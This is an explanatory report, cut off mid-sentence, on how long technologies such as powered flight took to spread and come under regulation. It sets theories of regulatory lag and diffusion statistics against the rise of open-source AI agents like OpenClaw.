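# From first demonstration to regulation: how long new technologies took to spread and be governed, and what this tells us about open-source AI agents

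## What is being timed: demonstration, spread and regulation

Inventions spread and come under law at different speeds. Economists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology among the people, firms or countries that could use it. Writers on law and policy tend to describe the delay in regulation as a lag, meaning the years in which people already use a technology, or already suffer from it, while no rule addresses it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed interest in how long both processes take. If cars and aircraft took decades to reach most people, and governments took decades to build regulators for them, the record may help in judging how long the same things will take with AI.

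Estimates of how long a technology took to spread or be regulated depend on a start date and an end date, and historians disagree about both more often than the commonly quoted round numbers imply. Most of the disagreements concern four dates: the first demonstration, the arrival of wide use, the first rule and the start of a working regulatory regime. Powered flight is a useful example because its dates are unusually well documented.

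### The four dates

The first demonstration is the first time someone gets a technology to work, whether or not the public sees it. For powered flight, it is usually dated to 17 December 1903, when Wilbur and Orville Wright flew at Kill Devil Hills, North Carolina. Smithsonian magazine's *1908*, by the Wright biographer Tom Crouch, describes how the brothers kept improving the machine, which by the autumn of 1905 could stay up for more than an hour. They then stopped flying for two and a half years because they feared that rivals would copy the design and wanted a patent and a signed sales contract first. At the start of 1908, almost nobody knew that powered flight was already four years old. Wilbur first flew before the public on 8 August 1908, near Le Mans in France, and Orville on 3 September at Fort Myer, Virginia.

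So a historian who cares about what was technically possible starts counting from 1903, or perhaps 1905, while one who cares about what a legislator could have known starts from 1908. The month in 1908 is also debatable, since Henry Farman won a French prize for a one-kilometre circuit that January, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes that Scientific American accepted the Wrights' claims in May, after some "semi-public" flights. The 1903 date is disputed too. Connecticut has a law declaring that one of its residents, Gustave Whitehead, flew in 1901, according to CTV News' *Connecticut officially recognizes Gustave Whitehead as first to fly*, but the Smithsonian Institution says he didn't.

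Wide use is even harder to date, because there is no agreed threshold for how many users make a technology widespread. U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Pioneering Years* puts American airline passengers at fewer than 6,000 in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929, which was rapid growth but still a tiny share of the population. By 1958 the annual total was some 53 million, according to AviationPros' *The FAA Flies High for 50 Years* (2008). But such totals count a businessman who flew every week many times, and Time's *Aviation*, from the early jet age, reported that eight in ten Americans had never flown. Airlines for America's *Air Travelers in America* (2026), a trade group's survey series, found that 63% of adults in 1977 had flown at some point, but only 25% had flown in the past year. The past-year figure has passed half only once in the published series, at 54% in 2015, so if wide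 use means that most adults fly in a given year, air travel in the United States has barely reached it.

The early numbers are also unreliable. General Aviation News (2010) estimates the commercial fleet at 1,000 aircraft in 1920 and only 217 in 1924, but notes that the manufacturers' association had trouble counting aircraft without a federal register. Good statistics on use often begin when a law requires registration, so the data are poorest for the years before the first rule.

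The first rule is the earliest binding law, regulation or court ruling aimed at a technology or applied to it. Sand, de Sousa Freitas and Pratt, in *An Historical Survey of International Air Law before the Second World War*, trace the first air law to 23 April 1784, when a Paris police official prohibited balloon flights without a special permit, one year after the Montgolfier brothers' first balloon. If the technology is aircraft in general, the first rule came more than a century before the Wrights. The survey also lists Prussian decrees from August and October 1910, and the UK Parliament dates royal assent for Britain's Aerial Navigation Act to 2 June 1911. All of these predate a Connecticut act of 8 June 1911, which covered the registration of "air ships" and the licensing of their operators. That act is often credited as the first aviation law, including in DeLuca's *Airborne Pioneers*.

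Connecticut also has rivals within the United States for the first aviation law. In 1908 the town of Kissimmee, Florida, banned flying machines from coming within ten feet of its streets and told its council to buy the marshal an aeroplane to enforce the ban. Smithsonian magazine's *The First U.S. Air Law Was In a Town Without Airplanes* adds that residents saw no aircraft overhead until 1911, and that some of them thought the ordinance was a practical joke on the mayor. Sand and colleagues note that President Wilson made it a federal offence in 1913 to fly across the Panama Canal, punishable by a $1,000 fine and a year in prison. That rule was binding, but it is hardly what people mean by the start of flight regulation in the United States.

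People who call a technology regulated usually mean that it has rules and a body that can inspect, license or punish. FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration* describes the Air Commerce Act of 20 May 1926 as the cornerstone of US federal regulation of aviation, but the Act changed nothing for pilots that day. The new Aeronautics Branch of the Department of Commerce inspected its first aircraft on 7 December and issued its first regulations on 31 December, according to FAA's profile *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. MacCracken, the official in charge, received the first federal pilot's licence on 6 April 1927.

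According to a passage reprinted in The Voluntaryist's *Chaos in the Air*, an American flier before the Act could "scarcely notice the existence of federal, state, or local authority". The Voluntaryist is an advocacy newsletter critical of regulators, and the passage may be exaggerated. Connecticut did assign someone to enforce its own act, first the Secretary of State and later the Commissioner of Motor Vehicles. Whether that amounted to a working regime is a matter of judgement, and two careful people could date the start of regulation 16 years apart.

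### One history, many lags

Measured in calendar years from the Wrights' first flight in 1903, the American lag is 8 years to the Connecticut act, 23 to the Air Commerce Act and 55 to the law that created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Counting from the public flights of 1908 shortens each lag by five years. Exact dates give slightly smaller figures, mainly because the first flight was in December.

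| End of the count | Years from 17 December 1903 | Years from 8 August 1908 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut act, 8 June 1911 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Air Commerce Act, 20 May 1926 | 22.4 | 17.8 |
| First federal pilot's licence, 6 April 1927 | 23.3 | 18.7 |
| Federal Aviation Act, 23 August 1958 | 54.7 | 50.0 |

The starting point changes by the same amount in every row, but this cuts the lag to Connecticut's law by about 60% and the lag to the 1958 Act by less than a tenth. Short lags are therefore sensitive to the choice of starting date, which can determine the answer for a technology only a year or two old.

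Another problem with the 55-year figure is that it counts to a reorganization in 1958, three decades after federal inspectors had started work. That year's law repealed and replaced the statutes of 1926 and 1938, as the FAA explains, and the new agency took over an existing organization. Congress made the change after several midair collisions and with jet airliners soon to enter service. It created a Federal Aviation *Agency*, which became an Administration only on 1 April 1967, so counting to the FAA under its current name would give 63 years. The lag for aviation in the United States can therefore be 3 years or 63, depending on which correct dates are used.

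The number can even be negative. If the clock starts when half of American adults had flown at least once, it starts after the FAA opened, judging by Time and the later polls.

### Rules, and things that resemble them

Some of the earliest controls on flying came from private organizations rather than the law. The Aero Club of America examined and licensed balloonists and aviators for years, which *Civil Aviation* (Binzer, 1945) calls "unofficial regulation". From July 1921, members of the National Aircraft Underwriters Association agreed to insure an aircraft against fire, theft or collision only if Underwriters' Laboratories, a safety-testing company now known as UL, had registered it. UL also registered pilots, who had to supply a flight history, a medical examination and two references. It published a booklet of air rules as well.

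The scheme was sensible, but few people joined. UL's *Safety Takes Flight* counts 47 pilots and 44 planes registered between 1921 and 1925. The country had an estimated 1,200 civil pilots at the start of that period. Only 11 aircraft earned a certificate of airworthiness. An insurance condition only affects people who want insurance, and a barnstormer with a cheap war-surplus biplane could do without it.

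An industry standard has a similar limit, since it reaches only the firms that adopt it or whose customers insist on it, and a voluntary code reaches only those who sign. A binding rule applies to everyone in the jurisdiction, willing or not, and the state can punish those who break it. According to UL's own history, it was becoming clear by 1923 that the government would have to step in. Private arrangements can fill a gap for a while and give lawmakers something to copy, but they are not regulation, so 1921 should not count as the year America began to regulate pilots.

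### Lag and delay

Complaints that regulation is slow can mean two opposite things, which the essayist Gwern Branwen distinguished in notes written in June 2013. Regulatory delay is the time between a technology becoming feasible and officials permitting it, as when a medicine that works is still awaiting approval. Regulatory lag is the time between a technology becoming feasible and the introduction of rules in response to it. American aviation before 1926 is mostly a case of lag, though an unusual one, because the industry's leaders were asking for federal rules.

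Branwen's regulatory lag is one form of what others call a governance lag, the time from a stated starting event to a first rule or a working regime. Branwen starts at feasibility. Someone more interested in safety might start at the first known harm. For powered aeroplanes, that was on 17 September 1908, when Orville Wright crashed at Fort Myer and his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, died. The Air Commerce Act came 17.7 years later.

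The same industry can pass from one condition to the other. Once the Aeronautics Branch began to license aircraft for interstate commerce, a builder with a sound new design had to wait for an inspector. A single figure for the "speed of regulation" can therefore mislead, because a government may be late to write its first rule for a technology and then slow to approve each improvement to it.

### Why AI agents entered the comparison

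Branwen counted software, and AI in particular, as a case of lag because it was mostly unregulated. AI agents have made the question more pressing. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages. A chatbot might suggest a better time for a meeting, while an agent can open the calendar and move the meeting. An open-source agent is one whose code anyone may download, change and run. The model it uses may still belong to a company and run on that company's machines, so a government that wants to control such an agent has at least two things it could regulate, the agent's code and the model.

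The best-known example is OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer (GamesBeat, *Nvidia announces NemoClaw for the OpenClaw community*), and its tasks include managing calendars, summarizing email and sending reminders (*Agents Unleashed*). Willison (2026) dates the first entry in its code history to 25 November. OpenClaw drew wide attention about two months later, in late January 2026, whereas the Wrights' machine had stayed out of public view for more than four years.

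Comparisons with earlier technologies followed almost at once. On 26 January TBPN Digest's *Clawdbot goes viral* (2026), which used one of OpenClaw's earlier names, likened the project to Napster, the early music-sharing service that showed what was possible before companies such as Apple built a business on it. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* placed OpenClaw in a line with the Linux operating system in 1991, the iPhone in 2007 and ChatGPT in 2022. In March Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that OpenClaw was growing faster than Linux had, according to Fierce Network. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says OpenClaw Is To Agentic AI What GPT Was To Chattybots* (2026) reports him saying that OpenClaw reached in weeks a level of adoption that took Linux three decades. Nvidia was launching a product for OpenClaw users that same week, and "adoption"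 is as hard to define here as "wide use" is for aircraft.

People look for precedents for open-source AI agents partly because the agents have so little history of their own. Some want to know who will make money from them, and others want a model for governing them. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), an essay from George Washington University, looks at commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet to ask whether AI needs a new regulatory framework or whether existing authorities can cope. The essay says the European Union passed its AI Act in March 2023, but the European Parliament approved it in March 2024. Measured from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the error shortens the lag from about sixteen months to four. Kelkar (2026) draws a lesson for advocates of open AI in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, which argues that the open-source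 software movement set out to free computer users but freed developers instead.

### What kinds of evidence exist

The evidence on these intervals is uneven. Legal scholars have theories about why law would lag behind technology, which others can test against the historical record. Economists have long statistical series on how machines and services spread in many countries, but these contain little about when rules arrived. Case histories give the order of events and sometimes the causes, but they mainly cover inventions that became famous, and historians rarely study technologies that fizzled out before anyone regulated them. Hacking tools, encryption and file sharing deserve particular attention because, as with open-source AI agents, anyone could make a copy and there was no factory to inspect.

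Comparing countries is also useful because the technology stays the same while the government differs. Comparisons between hazards can measure the lag from when harm became known, which suits readers more concerned with injuries than with inventions. Open-source agents can be observed directly, but OpenClaw offers only about a year of evidence. If no rule exists when the lag is measured, we know only that it is longer than the time elapsed so far. Statisticians call such a case censored. In 1925, for example, Congress had still not passed a general law on flying, so the lag was known only to be more than 21 years.

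## Theories of why law trails technology, and the objections to them

According to theories of why law trails technology, such delays are normal and have causes that recur from one technology to the next. A historian could explain a single delay, such as American pilots' wait until 1926 for a federal law, without a general theory. The earliest of these theories came from a sociologist who was thinking about factory accidents.

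### Cultural lag

William Ogburn set out the idea of "cultural lag" in 1922. He distinguished material things, such as houses and machines, from the "adaptive culture", the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to them. When material things change, the adaptive culture tends to follow later, sometimes by many years, and the two are poorly matched in the meantime.

His main test case was compensation for accidents at work in the United States. Such accidents were rare before mechanized industry, and a worker hurt through an employer's negligence could sue. As factories and railways multiplied, suing became a poor remedy. An employer could escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, was partly to blame, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's carelessness. Workmen's compensation laws replaced the lawsuit with an almost automatic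 payment. Germany had such a scheme by 1884. The American states adopted theirs mostly after 1910, and by January 1922 all but six of the 48 had one in force.

Ogburn could date the end of this lag fairly well, at about 1915. The start was harder to date because nobody had counted the early accidents. He estimated 3,500 deaths in 1870 by applying a death rate of one per thousand, taken from his own time, to the 3.5 million men then in industrial jobs. He thought this was more than enough to justify a law, so he placed the need for one between 1850 and 1870 and put the lag at about half a century.

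That lag is measured from when the law *should* have changed, which is a judgement rather than an event. Ogburn acknowledged that other supposed lags were often "a matter of argument and opinion", and that a proposal for reform does not prove there is a lag.

Some of Ogburn's explanations remain convincing. A lag can occur because nobody has invented a remedy, but Germany's scheme shows that one already existed in this case. Most state legislatures met only every two years, often briefly. More importantly, injured workers needed the change, but the decision belonged to society as a whole, including people who would have to pay for it. *Social Change*, an early analysis of the theory, mentions child labour laws and juvenile courts as other adjustments that followed industrialization late. Ogburn did not think lag was inevitable, but he thought adapting in advance would require a very high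 degree of planning and prediction.

### The Collingridge dilemma

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) also centres on the difficulty of prediction. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know, too much of the economy depends on the technology for them to change it.

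On this view, some delay is sensible. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries, describes regulators who wait on purpose because many inventions fail and a premature rule may be badly framed. But the technology becomes harder to control each year it grows.

Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer choices they could later reverse or correct, rather than rely on better forecasting. He also looked for what makes a mature technology inflexible, such as long lead times and large scale. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the work behind it. His advice is hard to apply to software that anyone can copy, because its developers can change it quickly but cannot recall the copies already made.

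Some researchers think forecasting deserves another try. Ball's *Predicting the traffic jam, not the automobile* reports on a team at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that asks readers to imagine behavioural scientists predicting the effects of social media before it existed. Such predictions would remove half of the dilemma, but the proposal has no track record yet. Genetic engineering, which came under control early, is a better test of whether people can act before they know the harm.

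### The pacing problem

The phrase "pacing problem" was the subtitle of a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) defines it as the notion that innovation is "increasingly outpacing" the ability of laws and regulations to keep up. This is a stronger claim than Ogburn's, which required only a delay, because it requires the gap to be growing.

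The gap between law and technology could grow because technologies spread faster. Margan argues that industrial technologies took years or decades to reach a large market, which gave regulators time, while digital ones reach many individuals quickly. Some companies use this speed deliberately. They become popular while their legal position is unclear, then enlist their customers to lobby against a ban. This method is nicknamed "Travis's law" after Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive of Uber.

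The gap could also grow because rulemaking slows down, which American administrative lawyers call ossification. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how procedural and analytical requirements have accumulated until agencies often avoid writing or updating rules.

Writers on AI tend to assume that the gap between technology and law is growing. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) contrasts exponential growth in AI capability with linear oversight, but its diagram of the two is conceptual and does not measure the speed of lawmaking.

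If use of a technology doubles every D months and a rule takes T months to arrive, use will have grown by a factor of 2^(T/D) by the time the rule arrives. Over 24 months, use grows 16-fold if it doubles every six months and 256-fold if it doubles every three.

By Ogburn's figures, the number of men in industrial work rose from 3.5 million in 1870 to about 10 million in 1900, doubling roughly every 20 years. At that rate, a fifty-year delay covers two and a half doublings, or less than a sixfold increase. If a technology spreads fast enough, a two-year delay can therefore leave more people exposed, relative to the starting number, than a fifty-year delay did in Ogburn's case.

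The formula fails once a technology begins to run out of new users. If 1% of potential users have it at the start, use can grow at most 100-fold, and with a three-month doubling time the formula exceeds that limit in the twentieth month. Growth slows well before the limit, because more and more of the people an existing user might persuade already have the technology. A logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then flattens into an S shape, accounts for this slowdown.

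| Doubling time while use is rare | Growth in 24 months, no ceiling | Starting from 1% of potential users | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4-fold | 3.9-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 6 months | 16-fold | 13.9-fold | 6.4-fold |
| 3 months | 256-fold | 72-fold | 9.7-fold |

So the doubling time matters much more for a technology that almost nobody uses yet than for one that a tenth of its potential users already have. Near saturation, another month without a rule adds hardly any users, although it prolongs whatever harm users suffer. The model also treats T as fixed, but legislators may hurry when something spreads alarmingly fast, so a short doubling time could also shorten the lag.

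### Four legal problems instead of one race

A single value for T also assumes that there is one rule to wait for. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, criticizes the familiar image of law racing technology because it treats each as being at a measurable stage of progress. She still accepts that new technology lets people do things that the writers of existing rules did not have in mind.

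In her account, this creates four problems. First, a new activity may need a law of its own, as railways did. Second, it may become unclear how an existing rule applies. In vitro fertilization made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth, so a rule giving custody to the "mother" no longer identified one person. Third, a rule may cover too much or too little. American courts used to admit business records as evidence only if they were the original entry or first permanent copy. This made little sense for computer records that staff constantly updated, and many courts altered the rule. Fourth, the reason for a rule may disappear. A California law of 1872 presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. Litigants used blood tests in paternity suits from the 1930s, but California did not let such tests rebut the presumption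 until 1980.

These problems call for different institutions, which work at different speeds. A judge can settle an uncertain application in a single case, and an expert agency can usually revise a detailed rule faster than a legislature. The law on a single technology may therefore be nearly current in one respect and decades behind in another.

Bennett Moses argues that better drafting can't remove the problem. A law that requires antilock brakes favours one device. A law that sets a maximum stopping distance treats all existing kinds of brake equally, but it would disadvantage an imaginary car that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. Only a rule as general as "preserve human life" would cover every future invention, and that would be too vague for a car manufacturer to apply.

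### Seeing, acting and compensating

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the delay in governing embodied AI (robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body) into three stages. Observational lag is the time before the technology's deployment and its effects on work become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected. The stages often, but not always, follow one another, and an institution may be slow even with good data.

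Liu's scheme is useful because it includes indicators. Observational lag is measured by how often firms report, how late the reports arrive and what share of deployments they cover. The other two lags are measured as intervals between dated events. A response counts as substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. This test is looser than the one for a first rule, since a formal review would end the institutional lag before anyone had a new legal duty.

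Liu also suggests automatic triggers. In a warehouse, for example, a review might start if the operating hours of autonomous machines rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. The numbers are illustrative, and Liu acknowledges that there is little data on such robots and that certification and installation costs may slow their spread. The observational part of the proposal is the most convincing, because a program that anyone may download has no register, just as American aircraft had no federal register in the early 1920s.

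### Was the law ever behind?

In all these accounts, the technology comes first and the law follows. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology studies, rejects that order in *The Ethics of Invention* (2016). She argues that the story of lagging law is historically inaccurate and favours whoever builds the technology.

Her starting point is common in her field. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* observes that academic specialists see technology as shaped by society, while public figures talk about AI as an independent force. Joshua Fairfield, an American law professor, goes further about law, writing in *Runaway Technology* that it "is often far ahead of technology".

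The history offers a good deal of support for this view. Property, contract and patent law affect what inventors do long before a legislature considers their inventions. The Wrights kept their aeroplane out of sight while they sought a patent, so patent law influenced even when the public learned that people could fly.

Ogburn's own example can also be used against him. The defences that blocked injured workers' claims dated from the industrial age itself. An English court introduced one in 1837, and American courts took up such defences in railway cases of 1841 and 1842. Other judges were equally quick to help the railways. Bennett Moses describes an Illinois case in which the state's supreme court treated a railway line as a public thoroughfare, so the company had no duty to fence it to protect its neighbours' animals. A later case was decided on the opposite view of the line, again in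 the railway's favour. The law had adapted to the new industry within a few years, but protection for the people the industry injured came late. Calling this a lag in "the law" hides who benefited from the rules in force.

Today, too, if people believe that no legislature could keep up with technology, companies' choices can become the rules by default. Fairfield (2021), in *Technology Law*, associates this claim with "Silicon Valley barons".

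The historical half of the objection seems largely right, but it changes how the interval should be described more than how long it lasted. Injured American workers still waited some seventy years after those railway cases for laws that reliably compensated them. A careful claim about a lag has to specify which rule was late and for whom, and a lag defined that way can still be measured.

The political half of this argument is weaker, because critics of technology companies also say that law trails technology. MIT Technology Review's *Laws and Ethics Can’t Keep Pace with Technology* objects that American employers can get into trouble for asking about an applicant's religion, yet can screen applicants by what they find on social media. Amin and colleagues use the pacing problem to argue for halting the release of AI models that fail safety checks. In a book from the Mercatus Center, a free-market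 research institute, a self-described techno-optimist says that some optimists welcome the law falling behind, while pessimists dread it. Builders also don't always gain from delay. The leaders of American aviation wanted a federal law and had to wait for it.

### The common-law case for restraint

Dickinson agrees that law applies to a new technology from the beginning, but concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technologies alone. Under the common law, judges develop general doctrines case by case, and these apply whatever tool someone uses, so it doesn't matter whether a robber carries a sword or a 3D-printed gun. When ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, existing defamation law could handle the question. A court ruling can count as a first rule, so the lag may end with the first lawsuit, and rulings on AI agents are as relevant as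 statutes.

His best historical example is the elevator. American judges held builders and owners to the ordinary standard of reasonable care, and in cases from 1880 and 1895 they declined to treat elevators as a nuisance or as imminently dangerous. Legislatures then added many detailed rules. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet a minute, just over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed attendants in 1901, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

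Dickinson thinks such laws do harm as well as looking foolish. Legislators have to guess where a technology is heading, and established companies help to write the rules and can afford to comply with them. Bad rules then stay in place because they are hard to change. A recent example is Mississippi's law requiring social networks to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small network, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, also small, said it lacked the means to comply. Rulers presented the licensing of printing presses as a public good, when it also protected their own power.

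Ogburn's evidence is the strongest reply, because it shows that a general doctrine did apply to industrial accidents and worked badly. In a New York study of 902 accidents, 44% of the injured received nothing, even after legislators and judges had softened the old defences. Bennett Moses adds that common-law rules can "become fossilized". She also describes how liability law gave American railways little reason to install safety equipment. Of the 94,787 new freight cars they put into service in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes, although such equipment could have saved many workers' lives. Congress passed a law requiring safety devices in 1893.

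The elevator laws Dickinson cites were also of mixed value, since some required safety clutches and automatic doors. He does not compare the injuries those laws prevented with what they cost, so he can't show that they did more harm than good. The disagreement is about how often courts need only clarify how existing law applies. Dickinson says this is usually enough, but concedes that new technology "very often" requires some legal innovation.

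The little direct evidence on whether early statutes hold back invention is inconclusive. *Does Regulating Emerging Technologies Promote Innovation?* (Lingnau 2025), a law student's comparison of patent applications, concludes that such statutes can encourage invention. Norway passed a law on testing self-driving vehicles, in force from 2018, and its average number of applications a year rose by 48%. In New Zealand, which had no such law, the average rose by 58%, though only from 1.6 to 2.6. Applications concerning biofuels rose much faster in Uruguay, which passed a biofuels law in 2007, than in New Zealand. But Uruguay also required fuel companies to blend in biofuel and offered tax incentives, so the increase may have little to do with legal clarity.

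### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What the record should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural lag | Protective rules arrive years after the need, especially when the people at risk are not the ones who would pay | Such rules often precede wide use |
| Collingridge dilemma | Early rules miss the harms that turn out to matter, and late rules are costly or weak | Early rules that address the right harm and last |
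| Pacing problem | Newer technologies go through more doublings before the first rule than older ones did | Lags shrink as fast as doubling times |
| Four legal problems | Courts and agencies close some gaps years before legislatures close others | All the gaps for one technology close together |
| Three-part lag | Governments with good deployment data usually respond sooner | Better data make no difference to the response |
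| Jasanoff's critique | Existing law shapes a technology early, and protection comes late where builders gain from its absence | The length of the delay has no relation to who gains |
| Common-law restraint | Old doctrines resolve most early disputes, while early statutes date quickly or protect incumbents | Victims go without a remedy until a statute arrives |

Several of these predictions could be true at once. For example, if rules have always taken about ten years to arrive, that would fit cultural lag. It would also fit the pacing problem if technologies now spread faster than they used to, but legal history alone cannot show whether they do.

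## Statistical studies of how fast technologies spread, from spindles to AI

Newer technologies spread faster than older ones by most of economists' measures. How much faster depends on what they count, because a technology can reach a country decades before most people there use it, and people can try it long before they do much work with it. The statistical study of these differences began with American farmers' switch to a new kind of corn seed.

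### Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve

Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing selected lines of the plant. It yielded some 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn, and seed producers began selling it on a large scale in the early 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the spread of the seed in each state and crop-reporting district:

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here Y(t) is the share of corn land under hybrid seed in year t, K is the ceiling the share approaches, b sets how fast the share rises, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Growth at any moment equals bY(1 − Y/K), which peaks when the share is half the ceiling, at t = −a/b. If b is 1, the share takes four years to go from 12% to 88% of the ceiling, and if b is 0.5, it takes eight.

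The curve reduces a long table of acreages to a starting date, a speed and a ceiling for each area, and Griliches then asked why these differed. Parts of Iowa had planted hybrids on a tenth of their corn land by 1936, while parts of Alabama reached that share only after 1948. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) attributes the South's late start to the supply of suitable seed rather than to conservative farmers. Hybrid corn was a method of breeding, not a single product, so breeders had to develop strains for each locality. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, partly because seed companies went first to the places where they expected the most profit.

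Once farmers could buy hybrid seed, they switched faster where it would earn them more. Profit also affected how much of the land was eventually planted with hybrids. By 1959 hybrids covered close to 100% of corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but they had levelled off at about 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where they were often unprofitable. In all regions, almost no farmers planted all their corn with hybrids the first time they tried them.

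An S-shaped curve can fit adoption data well without explaining why a technology spreads, because different models can produce the same shape. In epidemic models, people learn from earlier adopters. In other models, firms differ in size or skill, so the technology becomes worthwhile for each at a different time. Griliches later said that his curve had treated time as essentially exogenous, meaning that it took the passing of the years as given.

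The ceiling is also hard to estimate from early data. Suppose two technologies have the same b and are each used by 1% of people, but one will eventually reach 20% of the population and the other will reach everyone. In the time unchecked growth would take to double the number of users three times, the first reaches 5.9% and the second 7.5%, a difference that a survey could easily miss.

### Dating a technology's arrival

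For most technologies, nobody recorded what share of potential users had adopted them. Historians instead have counts of ships, telephones or kilowatt-hours, which reflect both the number of users and how much each one uses. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve once the data include this intensity of use.

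Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found another way to get a date out of such counts, using 15 technologies and 166 countries. Leaving aside its adjustments for national income, their model of a country's usage comes down to this:

log(usage) = c + gt + h × ln(t − T)

T is the year the country began to adopt the technology, c sets the country's overall level of use, and gt is a steady trend. The last term makes the curve bend, because its slope is h/(t − T), which is h/5 five years after arrival and h/50 after fifty years. Usage therefore climbs steeply at first, and then its growth slows towards the trend. The more sharply a country's curve is still bending, the more recently the technology probably arrived. Comin and Hobijn estimated g and h from American data, which they considered the most reliable, and then found the T that best fitted each other country's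 data. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

The 2008 version of Comin and Hobijn's paper uses steam and motor ships as an example. The American curve was already fairly flat when the data began, which implies that the country started adopting these ships in about 1813, 25 years after a steamboat patent of 1788. The estimates are 1868 for Argentina (a lag of 80 years), 1901 for Japan (113 years) and 1959 for Nigeria (171 years). The model fits Japan badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of the country's merchant fleet. In about a third of all cases, the method gives no usable date because the data are too noisy, start too late, or bend the wrong way after an upheaval such as a civil war.

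The average adoption lag was 45 years in the published paper and 47 in the earlier version. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Adoption had been speeding up for most of two centuries, which is evidence against the view that the pacing problem began with computers.

A technology can arrive in a country long before it is widely used, however. In the model, the number of telephones in a country affects c, while T depends only on when telephones began to spread there, so a country with very few telephones can have the same T as one with millions. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimated both quantities for 25 technologies and 139 countries. The average lag before a technology arrived was 42 years. Over two centuries,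 the gap in arrival dates between rich and poor countries had narrowed, but the gap in intensity of use had widened. Non-Western countries used the average technology about half as intensively as Western ones. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the two patterns together account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between 1820 and 2000.

### From spindles to 4G

The most recent study of this kind is *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and related rights. It covered 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks, electric cars, and wind and solar power to the older data, and found an average adoption lag of 41 years.

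| Technology | Invention date used | Mean lag in years | Usable estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning | 1779 | 117 | 25 of 34 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 38 of 63 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 49 of 139 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 73 of 118 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 60 of 121 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 | 39 of 96 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 of 62 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 63 of 64 |
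| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 21 of 26 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 of 45 |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | 8 | 23 of 110 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 43 of 87 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 32 of 54 |

According to the study's abstract, lags fell to 15 years for technologies introduced after 2000. The data include only two such technologies, 3G and 4G, with mean lags of 7 and 2 years. These can't average 15, so the figures in the table are the ones to use.

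The type of technology predicts the lag better than the country does. Differences between technologies alone explain 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries alone explain 28%. Together they explain 72%.

The decline in lags looks real, but the table exaggerates it, partly because of the choice of starting dates. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a cell made at Bell Labs in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, but they date 3G and 4G from their commercial launches in Japan and Norway, which leaves out the years engineers spent developing 4G. Also, the mobile data end in 2023, so the study could not have recorded a lag of more than 14 years for 4G, while the longest lags for spindles exceed 170 years. Personal computers are better evidence of the decline because even the slowest countries got them within about 19 years, well inside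 the period the data cover.

Only 57% of the estimates passed the study's quality test, which required an estimate to be statistically precise and to put a technology's arrival no more than ten years before its invention. The second condition is generous enough that, in at least a tenth of the countries with usable estimates for 4G, the estimated arrival is a year or more before 4G launched. The mobile figures also count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone.

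Developing economies use the average technology about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. The figure is 24% for cars and about 44% for the internet, even though the internet reached countries after an average of six years.

### Extending the trend to 2025

Fink and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the lag, which gives a formula for any year of invention. For all technologies and countries together it is:

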